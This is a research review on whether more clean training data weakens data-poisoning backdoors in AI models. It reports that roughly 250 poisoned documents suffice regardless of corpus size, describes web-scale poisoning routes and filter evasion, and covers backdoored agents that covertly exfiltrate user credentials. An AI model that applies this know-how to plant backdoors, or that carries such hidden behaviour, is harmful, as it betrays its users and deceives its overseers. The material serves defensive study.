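# Does More Clean Training Data Dilute Backdoors in AI Models?

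## What is a backdoor, and why would more clean data be expected to weaken it?

A backdoor in an AI model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a name, or a small patch in an image. An attacker plants the backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. Clean data is training data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

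The term "backdoor" comes from computer security, where it means hidden code that admits an intruder who knows the password. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applied the term to face recognition. The poisoned system identified different people as one chosen person whenever they wore a particular pair of reading glasses. In a language model, the hidden behaviour might be producing gibberish or answering a request that the model would otherwise refuse. If the model operates a computer as an agent, it might run a command that gives the attacker control of the machine.

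### How poison gets into a model

Developers train a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the data. In it, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens, mostly web text. A pretrained model can continue a text but is hard to use for much else, so developers turn it into an assistant or agent through further stages called post-training. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a typical current sequence. They pretrained on 100 billion tokens, fine-tuned on worked examples of good responses, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the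 attempts that succeed.

Outsiders can reach pretraining data more easily than post-training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out that companies often check and curate post-training data by hand, but nobody can verify every document in a pretraining corpus. They therefore assume an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining corpus. The attacker does not control where the text appears in the corpus, and does not know the model's design or what training will follow.

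*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could realistically get that much poisoned data into a training set. The first exploits image datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images later. Some of the domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one decides what later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. The second exploits Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a moderator reverts the edit minutes later. By a conservative estimate, 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles could have been poisoned this way.

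Carlini and colleagues carried out neither attack and found no sign that anyone else had. Six of the ten datasets they studied now come with checksums, which let users detect swapped images. Checksums don't protect against poisoned text that people post publicly, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that material injected into public web discussions shifted models towards the answers it promoted.

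A model trains on a poisoned example as it does on any other. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it reproduces a batch of examples a little better. If the trigger appears only alongside the attacker's behaviour, these adjustments link the two. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, showed this with a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They added a harmless-looking sentence to some negative reviews and labelled those reviews positive. With a poisoned share of 1%, the trained program misclassified about 95% of the negative reviews that contained the sentence.

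In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined a poisoned network that recognizes handwritten digits and found filters in its first layer that seemed to detect only the trigger. The rest of the network could recognize digits as before.

### How researchers measure it

The main measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Studies use this measure differently. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents, a training run counts as having installed the backdoor only if the rate reaches 90%. Hu and colleagues gave their agents 32 attempts at each prompt and, for their headline figures, counted a success if any attempt produced the attacker's command, because they reasoned that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. This rate is always at least as high as a single-attempt rate, so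 the two can't be compared directly.

Some backdoors need a different measure of success. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. They measured the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how improbable each token is under a language model, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

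Researchers test a model's behaviour without the trigger as well as the backdoor's success rate, because a model that misbehaves on every prompt is simply broken, and its developer will notice. Gu and colleagues found that their poisoned digit readers had error rates on ordinary images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned one, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the backdoor. Hu and colleagues ran a stricter test, using the same prompts with a neutral identifier in place of the trigger. The command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

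The last check uses near-miss triggers, which are phrases that resemble the real trigger. Souly and colleagues report the share of these prompts on which the model behaves normally. A low share would mean that the model reacts to odd phrases in general, which makes the backdoor less precise and easier to find by accident. All these measures matter for the question of clean data because extra clean data might weaken a backdoor, or leave it just as strong but harder to detect.

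### The dilution argument

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in a dataset, and the poisoning rate is their share of all the training data. Dai and Chen write the rate as α = m/n, where m is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of training examples. Dilution means lowering the rate by adding clean data while the count stays fixed.

Suppose a backdoor takes hold only when poison makes up some share r of the corpus. An attacker facing a corpus of D tokens then needs r × D tokens of poison. Developers also tend to increase D as models grow. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is to train on about 20 tokens per model parameter, which gives a "compute-optimal" corpus. For a model with P parameters, the attacker would then need about 20 × r × P tokens of poison, an amount that grows in proportion to the model's size.

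If r is 0.1%, an attacker must plant 12 million tokens to backdoor a model with 600 million parameters, which trains on 12 billion tokens. The attacker must plant 260 million tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters, and a billion for a corpus of a trillion tokens. Poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so the three attacks would take roughly 7,000, 155,000 and 600,000 documents. The developer gets this protection simply by training larger models, and an attacker who tries to keep up has to plant so much that someone may notice.

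Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, describe this view as widely held about image generators. Earlier attacks on image classifiers had needed poisoning rates of 5% to 20%. Generators train on hundreds of millions of images or more, so an attack at those rates would need millions of poisoned images, which most people thought was infeasible. There was also some evidence for the view. Carlini and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate a great deal of random error in their training labels, so one might expect them to tolerate a little deliberate error too.

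The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that an attacker needs a fixed share of the whole corpus, and there were early reasons to doubt that. Carlini and colleagues poisoned 1,000 images in a dataset of some 400 million, or 0.00025%, and in 60% of cases made the model misclassify a picture they had picked in advance. Shan and colleagues argue that an attack on how an image generator depicts dogs competes only with the clean images of dogs and closely related things, not with the whole dataset. In the 600-million-image dataset they examined, more than 92% of concepts were each associated with fewer than 240,000 images. Their own attack, which needs no trigger and so is not a backdoor, took control of a single concept with fewer than 100 specially made images. By the same reasoning, a backdoor with a very rare trigger would have almost no clean data to compete with.

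Model size could also work against dilution. Larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, and this might offset the extra clean data they are trained on.

The dispute is easier to see with a hypothetical corpus that starts with 100,000 documents, 100 of them poisoned, and then gains only clean ones.

| Total documents | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents needed if the attack requires a 0.1% share |
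|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.001% | 10,000 |

If the backdoor's success depends on the rate, it should work only in the top row, whereas if it depends on the count, it should work equally well in all three. Testing this requires changing one quantity while holding the other fixed. Removing 90 poisoned documents from the smallest corpus would also lower the rate to about 0.01%, but it would leave only 10 poisoned documents, so a failed attack would fit either explanation.

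### Why the field thought in percentages

Early backdoor research mostly reported the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that work on poisoning typically gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, and they reported that their own attack on digit-recognition models succeeded when 10% of the training images were poisoned. Chen and colleagues objected that the shares in earlier work, around 20%, made attacks impractical, and they reported counts instead. In a training set of about 600,000 examples, one type of backdoor took 5 poisoned examples and another took about 50, which is less than 0.01% of the set.

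For most of this work, it hardly mattered whether the poisoned data was measured as a percentage or a count. Dai and Chen had 10,000 training reviews, so "1%" and "about 100 reviews" mean the same amount. The choice matters only when someone applies the result to a dataset of another size, and pretraining corpora differ in size by factors of hundreds.

Pretraining research nevertheless adopted the percentage as its measure of poisoning. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the corpus and argued that this was practical. If an attacker can alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, and Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of a typical open corpus, then the attacker can poison up to 0.27% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone. They also found that a simple gibberish backdoor survived post-training when only 0.001% of the corpus was poisoned. But they trained models of every size on the same 100 billion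 tokens and lowered the poisoning rate by removing poison. This reduced the number of poisoned examples along with the rate, so the results cannot show which of the two mattered.

In 2025, Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed, rather than their percentage of the corpus, as the corpus grew with the model. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size they tried. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, objects in its summary that poisoning a fixed percentage of a large corpus would take more poisoned text than would ever plausibly exist.

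Papers still often report poisoning as a rate. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 5% or lower as the usual range, on the grounds that an outside attacker can influence only a little of the data and has to avoid notice. Hu and colleagues give rates from 0.1% down to 0.0005%. All their models trained on 100 billion tokens, so those rates correspond to 100 million down to 500,000 poisoned tokens.

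### Four questions inside "scale"

The claim that scale dilutes backdoors runs together four questions, and each has its own evidence.

- Does clean data mixed in with the poison weaken the backdoor? This is dilution proper, and testing it takes training runs that add clean data while the poison count stays the same.
- Does clean data that comes after the poison remove it? Here the model already has the backdoor and goes on training without any poison. Persistence is how much of the backdoor remains. Post-training poses this question for every backdoor that enters during pretraining.
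- Does a larger model resist poison better, or worse? Larger models usually come with larger corpora, so a fair test has to hold the data still while the parameter count changes.
- Does it matter what the clean data contains? Most of a web corpus has nothing to do with the poison. Contrastive clean data matches the poisoned examples in task and format but lacks the trigger and the behaviour, while corrective data trains directly against the behaviour. According to Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, the usual expectation is that clean examples weaken an attack or at worst leave it unchanged. They found cases in which contrastive clean data made the backdoor stronger.

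A developer who moves to a larger model often changes several of these things at once, and experiments differ in which ones they hold fixed. Hu and colleagues, for instance, used the same corpus for every model, so a difference between their small and large models at a given poisoning rate is evidence about the effect of model size but not about the effect of a larger corpus.

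## Does a larger pretraining corpus stop a fixed number of poisoned documents from working?

For simple backdoors and corpora of up to 260 billion tokens, a larger pretraining corpus does not stop a fixed number of poisoned documents from working. The evidence comes mainly from fixed-count experiments by Souly and colleagues, who pretrained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million (600M), 2 billion (2B), 7 billion (7B) or 13 billion (13B) parameters. The researchers trained each size on a compute-optimal corpus, so the largest models processed more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the compute-optimal amount, which varies the amount of data while keeping model size fixed.

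For each of the eight pairings of model and corpus, the team trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random in the training data. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, because training runs differ by chance.

### The gibberish experiments

The backdoor in these runs is the gibberish one, which Souly and colleagues measured by perplexity. They had each model continue 300 passages that it had not trained on, with and without the trigger. For a continuation of T tokens,

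perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ) )

where p(xₜ) is the probability that a language model assigns to token t, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 is what you would get by picking every token at random from 50 equally likely ones. Without the trigger, the trained models wrote text with a perplexity of at most about 50. The team set the threshold for success at an increase of 50 because the text had visibly degraded by then.

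This measure is better for detecting a backdoor than for judging its strength. An average increase of 240 over 300 prompts could mean mild gibberish on all of them or complete gibberish on half.

With 500 poisoned documents, the four compute-optimal models behaved almost identically. In the curves Anthropic published, the trigger has no effect for the first 20% to 25% of training. Its effect then rises steeply in all four models, and at the end of training the trigger raises perplexity by about 355 to 460.

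With 250 documents, all four models still ended up with a working backdoor, but its timing and strength varied more. The 2B model acquired it first, a little before the midpoint of training. The 7B and 13B models followed at 55% to 60% of training, and the 600M model at about 75%. The 600M model also had the smallest final increase, about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. If clean data diluted the backdoor, the 600M model should have acquired it earliest and most strongly, because it had the least clean data.

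With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size, apparently because training ended before the models had seen enough of them. In the successful runs, the 7B and 13B models began to produce gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, the 2B model after 100 to 200, and the 600M model after 150 to 250. The team tested no counts between 100 and 250, so "near-constant" here means constant to within a factor of about two.

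The 250 poisoned documents total about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600M model's 12-billion-token corpus and 0.00016% of the 13B model's 260-billion-token corpus. That is one poisoned document per 48 million tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 1.04 billion in the larger. If the attack had required the same 0.0035% share in both, it would have taken about 5,400 documents to poison the 13B model.

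### Separating the corpus from the model

Model size and corpus size rise together in the main comparison, so the larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples might be masking a real effect of the extra clean data.

The runs on half and double the data test this directly. For both the 600M and the 2B model, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents on all three corpora, although the largest held four times as much clean text as the smallest. Suppose the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs grows as Dᵃ, where D is the size of the corpus. If the attack needs a fixed share of the data, a is 1, and quadrupling the corpus quadruples that number. The curves clearly exclude this, but they don't exclude a small value of a such as 0.2, which would raise the number by about a third. An increase that small would be hard to distinguish from the variation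 between runs.

In the 7B and 13B models, a run with 500 poisoned documents reaches its 125th a quarter of the way through training, while a run with 250 reaches it halfway. By then the second run has processed twice as much clean text, yet the backdoor appears after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both. This comparison is imperfect because the two runs are at different stages of training, but it holds model size constant in the larger models, where the team didn't vary the corpus.

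### Language switching in Pythia

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested more variations on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). Researchers can load a checkpoint and continue training much as the developers did. The backdoor in these tests makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger. Unlike a backdoor that produces gibberish, this one requires the model to write coherent German.

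The team resumed training at the halfway point and ran it for 300 steps, with 1,024 text samples per batch and poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the samples. A run at 5% takes six steps to train on 300 poisoned samples, while a run at 0.1% takes nearly all 300 steps and also trains on about 300,000 clean samples. When the team compared runs after equal numbers of poisoned samples, the success rates were about the same.

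Even 0.1% is dense compared with the from-scratch runs, however. It is one poisoned sample per roughly two million tokens, about 500 times denser than 250 documents in the 13B model's corpus. The Pythia runs therefore extend the result to a second behaviour and a different model, but they don't test sparser poisoning.

How densely the poison was packed into batches did matter. In one set of runs, Souly and colleagues made poisoned batches 10%, 25% or 50% poison and inserted them at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Denser batches needed more poisoned samples in total to reach the same success rate, but for a given density, the interval between poisoned batches hardly mattered. The researchers suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poison, so samples that share a step are partly wasted.

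Poisoned documents scattered across the open web would rarely land in the same batch. With batches the size of Pythia's, about 2.1 million tokens, 250 documents in a 260-billion-token corpus would turn up about once every 500 batches. The packing result complicates a remark in Anthropic's summary that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make the page bigger. If separate training steps matter, one long page may work less well than the same text spread over many pages. The from-scratch runs can't settle this because they didn't compare a few long documents with many short ones.

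In a final set of runs, the team tested whether a model that has already trained on a lot of clean data is harder to poison. They took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps. The earliest had trained on about 73 billion tokens and the latest on roughly 300 billion. The team then trained each version on ten batches containing only poisoned data, using the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to keep the comparison fair. All three switched languages reliably after four poisoned batches. With Pythia's original learning rates, they needed about the same number of batches, though the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results.

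Four such batches contain about 4,000 poisoned samples, far more than 250, which fits the finding that packed poison is inefficient. The clean data in this experiment came before the poison instead of around it. The result therefore shows that long clean training does not protect a model from later poison, which is slightly different from a claim about dilution.

Souly and colleagues also had a program search for a simple formula linking the attack success rate (ASR) to the amount of poison β and the size of the dataset n. For Pythia it found

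ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

in which n does not appear at all. If β counts fully poisoned batches, which is the reading that fits the checkpoint results, the formula gives a success rate of 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same range of data equally well, so its form shouldn't carry much weight outside that range.

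### A check from another team

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* provides some further evidence, though the study had a different purpose and its attack isn't a backdoor, because it has no trigger. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65M to 1.3B parameters, on corpora that included short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model rated a statement favouring the promoted company as more probable than the same statement with the names swapped, and compared the result with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

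Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter at a fixed poisoning rate, so the number of poisoned documents grew with the corpus. If only the rate mattered, and model size made no difference, the shift at a given rate would be the same in every model. At a rate of 0.1%, the shift was similar across models, at 19 to 21 percentage points. At 0.001%, it grew from 3.0 points in the 65M model to 11.2 points in the 1.3B model, whose corpus contained 20 times as many poisoned documents.

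Their figures also allow a closer comparison, between runs that had similar amounts of poison at rates ten times apart.

| Poisoned tokens, roughly | Smaller model, higher rate | Shift in points | Larger model, lower rate | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 280,000 | 65M at 0.01% | 9.5 | 709M at 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | 150M at 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001% | 11.2 |
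| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65M at 0.1% | 18.6 | 709M at 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.2 to 6 million | 150M at 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the shifts differ by less than two points. In the other, they differ by almost five, in the direction that dilution predicts. That difference could be noise, since the test used only 20 held-out question-and-answer examples for each pair of companies, or a modest real effect of the extra clean data. The two models in each pair also differ in size, so, as in the main gibberish comparison, the effect of more clean data can't be separated from the effect of model size. Still, the amount of poison predicts these results much better than its share of the training data does, and the results come from a different team and concern a different behaviour from those in Souly and colleagues' work.

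### Corpora of trillions of tokens

Current models train on far more than 260 billion tokens, and often on far more than the compute-optimal amount. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) lists a 1.7B Qwen3 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, about a thousand times its compute-optimal corpus. In a case like this, the corpus has grown but the model hasn't, so the argument that a bigger model compensates for a bigger corpus no longer applies.

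Gaperon, Godey and colleagues' family of open French-English models, comes closest to testing this. The team trained models with 1.5B, 8B and 24B parameters on 3, 4 and 2 trillion tokens, respectively. During pretraining, they planted two harmless backdoors, one that switches the output from English to French and one that switches it to German. Each backdoor had 25,600 poisoned samples, which were spread through the corpus and each used once.

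After training, the team added the triggers to 1,000 web documents from a crawl newer than the training data. The 1.5B model switched language about 90% of the time, the 8B model 98% to 99%, and the 24B model 99%. This test was larger and run by another team, but it was not fully independent, because the poisoned samples came from the UK AI Security Institute through a collaboration that included Souly.

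The table puts these runs beside the gibberish experiments and adds a case that nobody has tested.

| Model | Corpus in tokens | Poisoned samples | Tokens per poisoned sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 250 | 48 million | Works, but weaker |
| 2B | 40 billion | 250 | 160 million | Works |
| 7B | 140 billion | 250 | 560 million | Works |
| 13B | 260 billion | 250 | 1.04 billion | Works |
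| Gaperon 24B | 2 trillion | 25,600 per trigger | 78 million | 99% switch |
| Gaperon 1.5B | 3 trillion | 25,600 per trigger | 117 million | About 90% switch |
| Gaperon 8B | 4 trillion | 25,600 per trigger | 156 million | 98% to 99% switch |
| Hypothetical model | 36 trillion | 250 | 144 billion | Untested |

Gaperon shows that trillions of clean tokens alone do not prevent a backdoor from forming, even in a 1.5B model trained on 100 times its compute-optimal amount of data. The 8B model had twice as much clean text per poisoned sample as the 24B model, but its backdoor success rates were less than a percentage point lower.

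But the Gaperon team used about 100 times as many poisoned samples as the smallest successful attack in the gibberish experiments, and the samples were several times denser in the training data than in the 13B run. All the Gaperon results are therefore consistent with the view that a backdoor needs one poisoned sample per few hundred million tokens. Repeating the experiment with 250 samples instead of 25,600 would be much more informative.

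More tests of this kind are possible because the poisoned models are public. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) already uses two of the Gaperon models to study backdoor removal, with the language-switching triggers from their original pretraining. *Apertus* (2025) describes another pretraining corpus with deliberate, benign poison. That corpus has very few poisoned examples, partly to explore scales of poisoning that nobody had studied.

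The 36-trillion-token corpus is 3,000 times the size of the one the 600M model trained on. If an attack needed a fixed share of the corpus, the number of poisoned documents required would also rise 3,000-fold, from 250 to 750,000. If the number instead grew in proportion to corpus size raised to the power of 0.2, which the half-and-double runs can't rule out, it would rise about fivefold, to around 1,250. An attacker would find 1,250 documents far easier to reach than 750,000, so the practical conclusion doesn't depend on the count being exactly constant.

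This depends on the trend continuing, and it might not, because clean training after the poison slowly weakens the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. With 144 billion tokens between one poisoned document and the next, a model might lose what it learned from the first before it reached the second. In that case, 250 documents would stop working once they were spaced far enough apart. The experiments show that this spacing would have to be more than a billion tokens for the gibberish backdoor, but they give no upper limit.

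### Simple behaviours

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching because both are easy to measure in a raw pretrained model. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is much harder to study at this stage, because a raw model will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. The backdoor becomes visible only after further training has taught the model to refuse. The evidence that the required number of poisoned documents stays constant is therefore strongest for behaviours that matter least to an attacker with serious aims.

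More complex behaviours seem to need more poison. Hu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or one per 40 million tokens, the model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The gibberish attack used a tenth as many documents, but they were longer, so the total amount of poison was similar, at about 420,000 tokens compared with 500,000 for the command attack.

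The comparison is rough because the 1.4% comes from a single training run, and the model had already gone through post-training, which may have removed some of the backdoor. It still shows that the number of poisoned documents needed is not always 250.

The claim about dilution is only that the number of poisoned documents needed doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. It could still be true if complex behaviours needed more poisoned documents than simple ones. Hu and colleagues' runs can't test the claim for commands because they all used one corpus.

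### Does planted text reach the corpus at all?

All of these experiments put the poison straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get it past the crawlers that collect web pages and the filters that discard most of those pages. Graf and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely poisoned comments on public web pages are to get through. They simulated the attack rather than posting on real sites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many pretraining corpora, replaced existing comments with their own, and ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3, an open corpus.

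The estimate multiplies three factors. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the step that extracts plain text from a web page. Of the remaining pages, 5.5% passed the other filters, which check for repetition, language and writing quality, among other things. The product is about 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the final corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts on pages chosen at random. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider that feasible with automated posting. But the first factor is low mostly because of pages that have no comments. About 4% of the comments that someone manages to place would survive.

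The comparison with 250 documents makes the attack look easier than the evidence supports. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would total fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiments. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments inside otherwise normal pages can create a backdoor. The 3.4% figure probably also overstates the attacker's opportunity, since fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accept them without an account. Other developers' filters could be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

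Unlike dilution, filtering cuts the number of poisoned pages while hardly changing the poisoning rate, because it removes clean pages too. After text extraction, pages with ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%, so filtering removed about 95% of the poisoned pages. This brings little benefit if only the rate matters, but if the count matters, filtering gives real protection, and more than adding clean text would.

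Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison that had already passed the filters. Gibberish paired with a trigger, the poison behind the best-tested backdoor, survived in only 1.2% of documents. For poison meant to unlock harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7%, although the harmful text survived in 70%. Claims favouring one company over another, which read like normal prose, survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore help less against a backdoor that used ordinary words for both its trigger and its behaviour.

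Some evidence also comes from text that people have actually planted on the web. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Some of these tools trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and one serves text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one page in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset. We can't calculate a survival rate from these counts, because FineWeb may not cover the crawls that contain the other documents.

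They also ran the faulty code through a public filtering pipeline for programming data. It passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code, even though two thirds of the samples contained fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic. For the maze pages, a trivial change in punctuation raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check a document's form, so they offer little protection against well-formatted poison that reads normally.

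## Does the same hold when the poison is in the fine-tuning data?

When the poison is in the fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again matters far more than their share of the data, at least when the model learns by imitating example answers. This may not hold for training on human preferences, where there is less evidence and some of it suggests the opposite.

### A hundredfold more clean data

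Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data much more widely. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model that already refuses harmful requests, and planted a backdoor that makes it comply when the trigger is present. Each dataset randomly mixed three kinds of example: ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful request and the trigger with a harmful answer. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and made one training pass through each dataset.

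For a given number of poisoned examples, the success rate barely changed as clean data increased. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. One model that the team examined more closely had been trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of them without it.

The number of refusals in these datasets always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so only the ordinary instructions increased. The runs therefore show that unrelated clean data doesn't dilute this backdoor, but they didn't test the effect of thousands of extra refusals. Shan and colleagues argue that poison in image generators competes only with clean data on the same subject, which would suggest that refusals matter more than ordinary instructions.

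Batching is another complication. The team trained on 32 examples per step, so in a dataset of 1,000, the 50 poisoned examples are spread over only about 31 steps. In a dataset of 100,000, nearly every poisoned example gets its own step. If separate steps make the poison more effective, as the team suspects from its pretraining runs, the extra clean data may have helped the attacker a little even while it lowered the poisoning rate.

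Their runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, avoid this problem because each step used a single example. The backdoor made the model answer English questions in German. Its success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. If the attack had needed even a 5% share, the largest dataset would have required 5,000 poisoned examples.

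Because of the cost, the team ran most settings at the largest size only once, so the number of poisoned examples needed could rise modestly within the range of 50 to 90 without showing up in the results. They also repeated the harmful-request attack on GPT-3.5-turbo. Extra clean data again made little difference, but the attack needed more poisoned examples than it had on Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

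Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found much the same over a narrower range in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They planted a backdoor using poisoned examples that paired a harmful request with a one-word agreement and no harmful answer. Some models then went on to give the harmful answer. The success rate rose steeply up to about 50 poisoned examples and then levelled off, with little difference between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

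### A formula for the effect of clean data

Souly and colleagues also had their formula-searching program fit the Llama results. It found

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the poison count. With no poison, 0.86^β equals 1, and the success rate is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks 0.86^β by 14%. As that term approaches zero, so does the exponent, and the success rate climbs towards a ceiling of 86%.

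To see what clean data costs the attacker, fix the success rate at some value s and take logarithms:

0.86^β × ln n = ln(0.86/s)

The right-hand side doesn't change, so if ln n grows, 0.86^β has to shrink by the same factor. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln n from 6.9 to 11.5, a factor of 5/3. The attacker therefore needs k more poisoned examples, where 0.86^k = 3/5, and

k = ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86) ≈ 0.511 / 0.151 ≈ 3.4

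This holds for any success rate below the ceiling. A hundred times as much data costs the attacker between three and four extra examples.

| Target success rate | Poison needed, n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | At n = 100,000 if the share had to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.9 | 18.8 | 20.3 | about 1,700 |
| 80% | 30.2 | 32.1 | 33.6 | about 3,000 |

The team's warning that other formulas would fit equally well applies here too. Small changes to the data, or to the operations the program may use, can produce a different formula. This one doesn't fully fit the team's own results, since it can't exceed 86% and the model with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%.

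For the language-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, the program found ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β). With a base of exactly 0.9, this formula gives 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 that the runs needed. Rounding may explain the gap, since a base of 0.94 would also round to 0.9 and would give 54 to 63. The hundredfold increase in data would then require about nine more poisoned examples instead of five. So 3.4 is not a precise constant, but in both formulas the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

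### The learning rate matters more than the clean data

The learning rate, a routine training setting, had a much larger effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets of 1,000 examples at different learning rates. At the highest rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. At one sixteenth of that rate, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples to reach the same level. Llama, fine-tuned on datasets of 10,000 examples, also required more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

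This makes sense if a backdoor forms once the poisoned examples have moved the model's parameters far enough, since the learning rate sets how far each example moves them. But the number of poisoned examples needed isn't inversely proportional to the learning rate. If it were, the lowest learning rate would have required 320.

Cutting the learning rate sixteenfold gave more protection than increasing the clean data a hundredfold, although it also slows the learning the developer wants. All these figures are for poison scattered at random through the dataset. The results change when all the poison comes at the start or end of fine-tuning.

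### A backdoor that runs commands

A chat model can already switch languages and drop a refusal. *SilentCall*, published in September 2026, tests a more demanding behaviour. It fine-tunes an agent to answer requests by running commands on a computer. Once the date in the agent's instructions reaches a chosen year, the agent adds a second command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker, and its reply doesn't mention it.

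The team trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even where poison made up almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The team concludes that the number of poisoned examples decides the outcome. As further support, they report that installation showed no steady trend when they grouped the runs by poisoning rate.

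| Poisoning rate | Runs that installed the backdoor | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| 15% to 25% | 2 of 29 | 7% |
| 25% to 35% | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| 35% to 45% | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| 45% to 55% | 12 of 25 | 48% |
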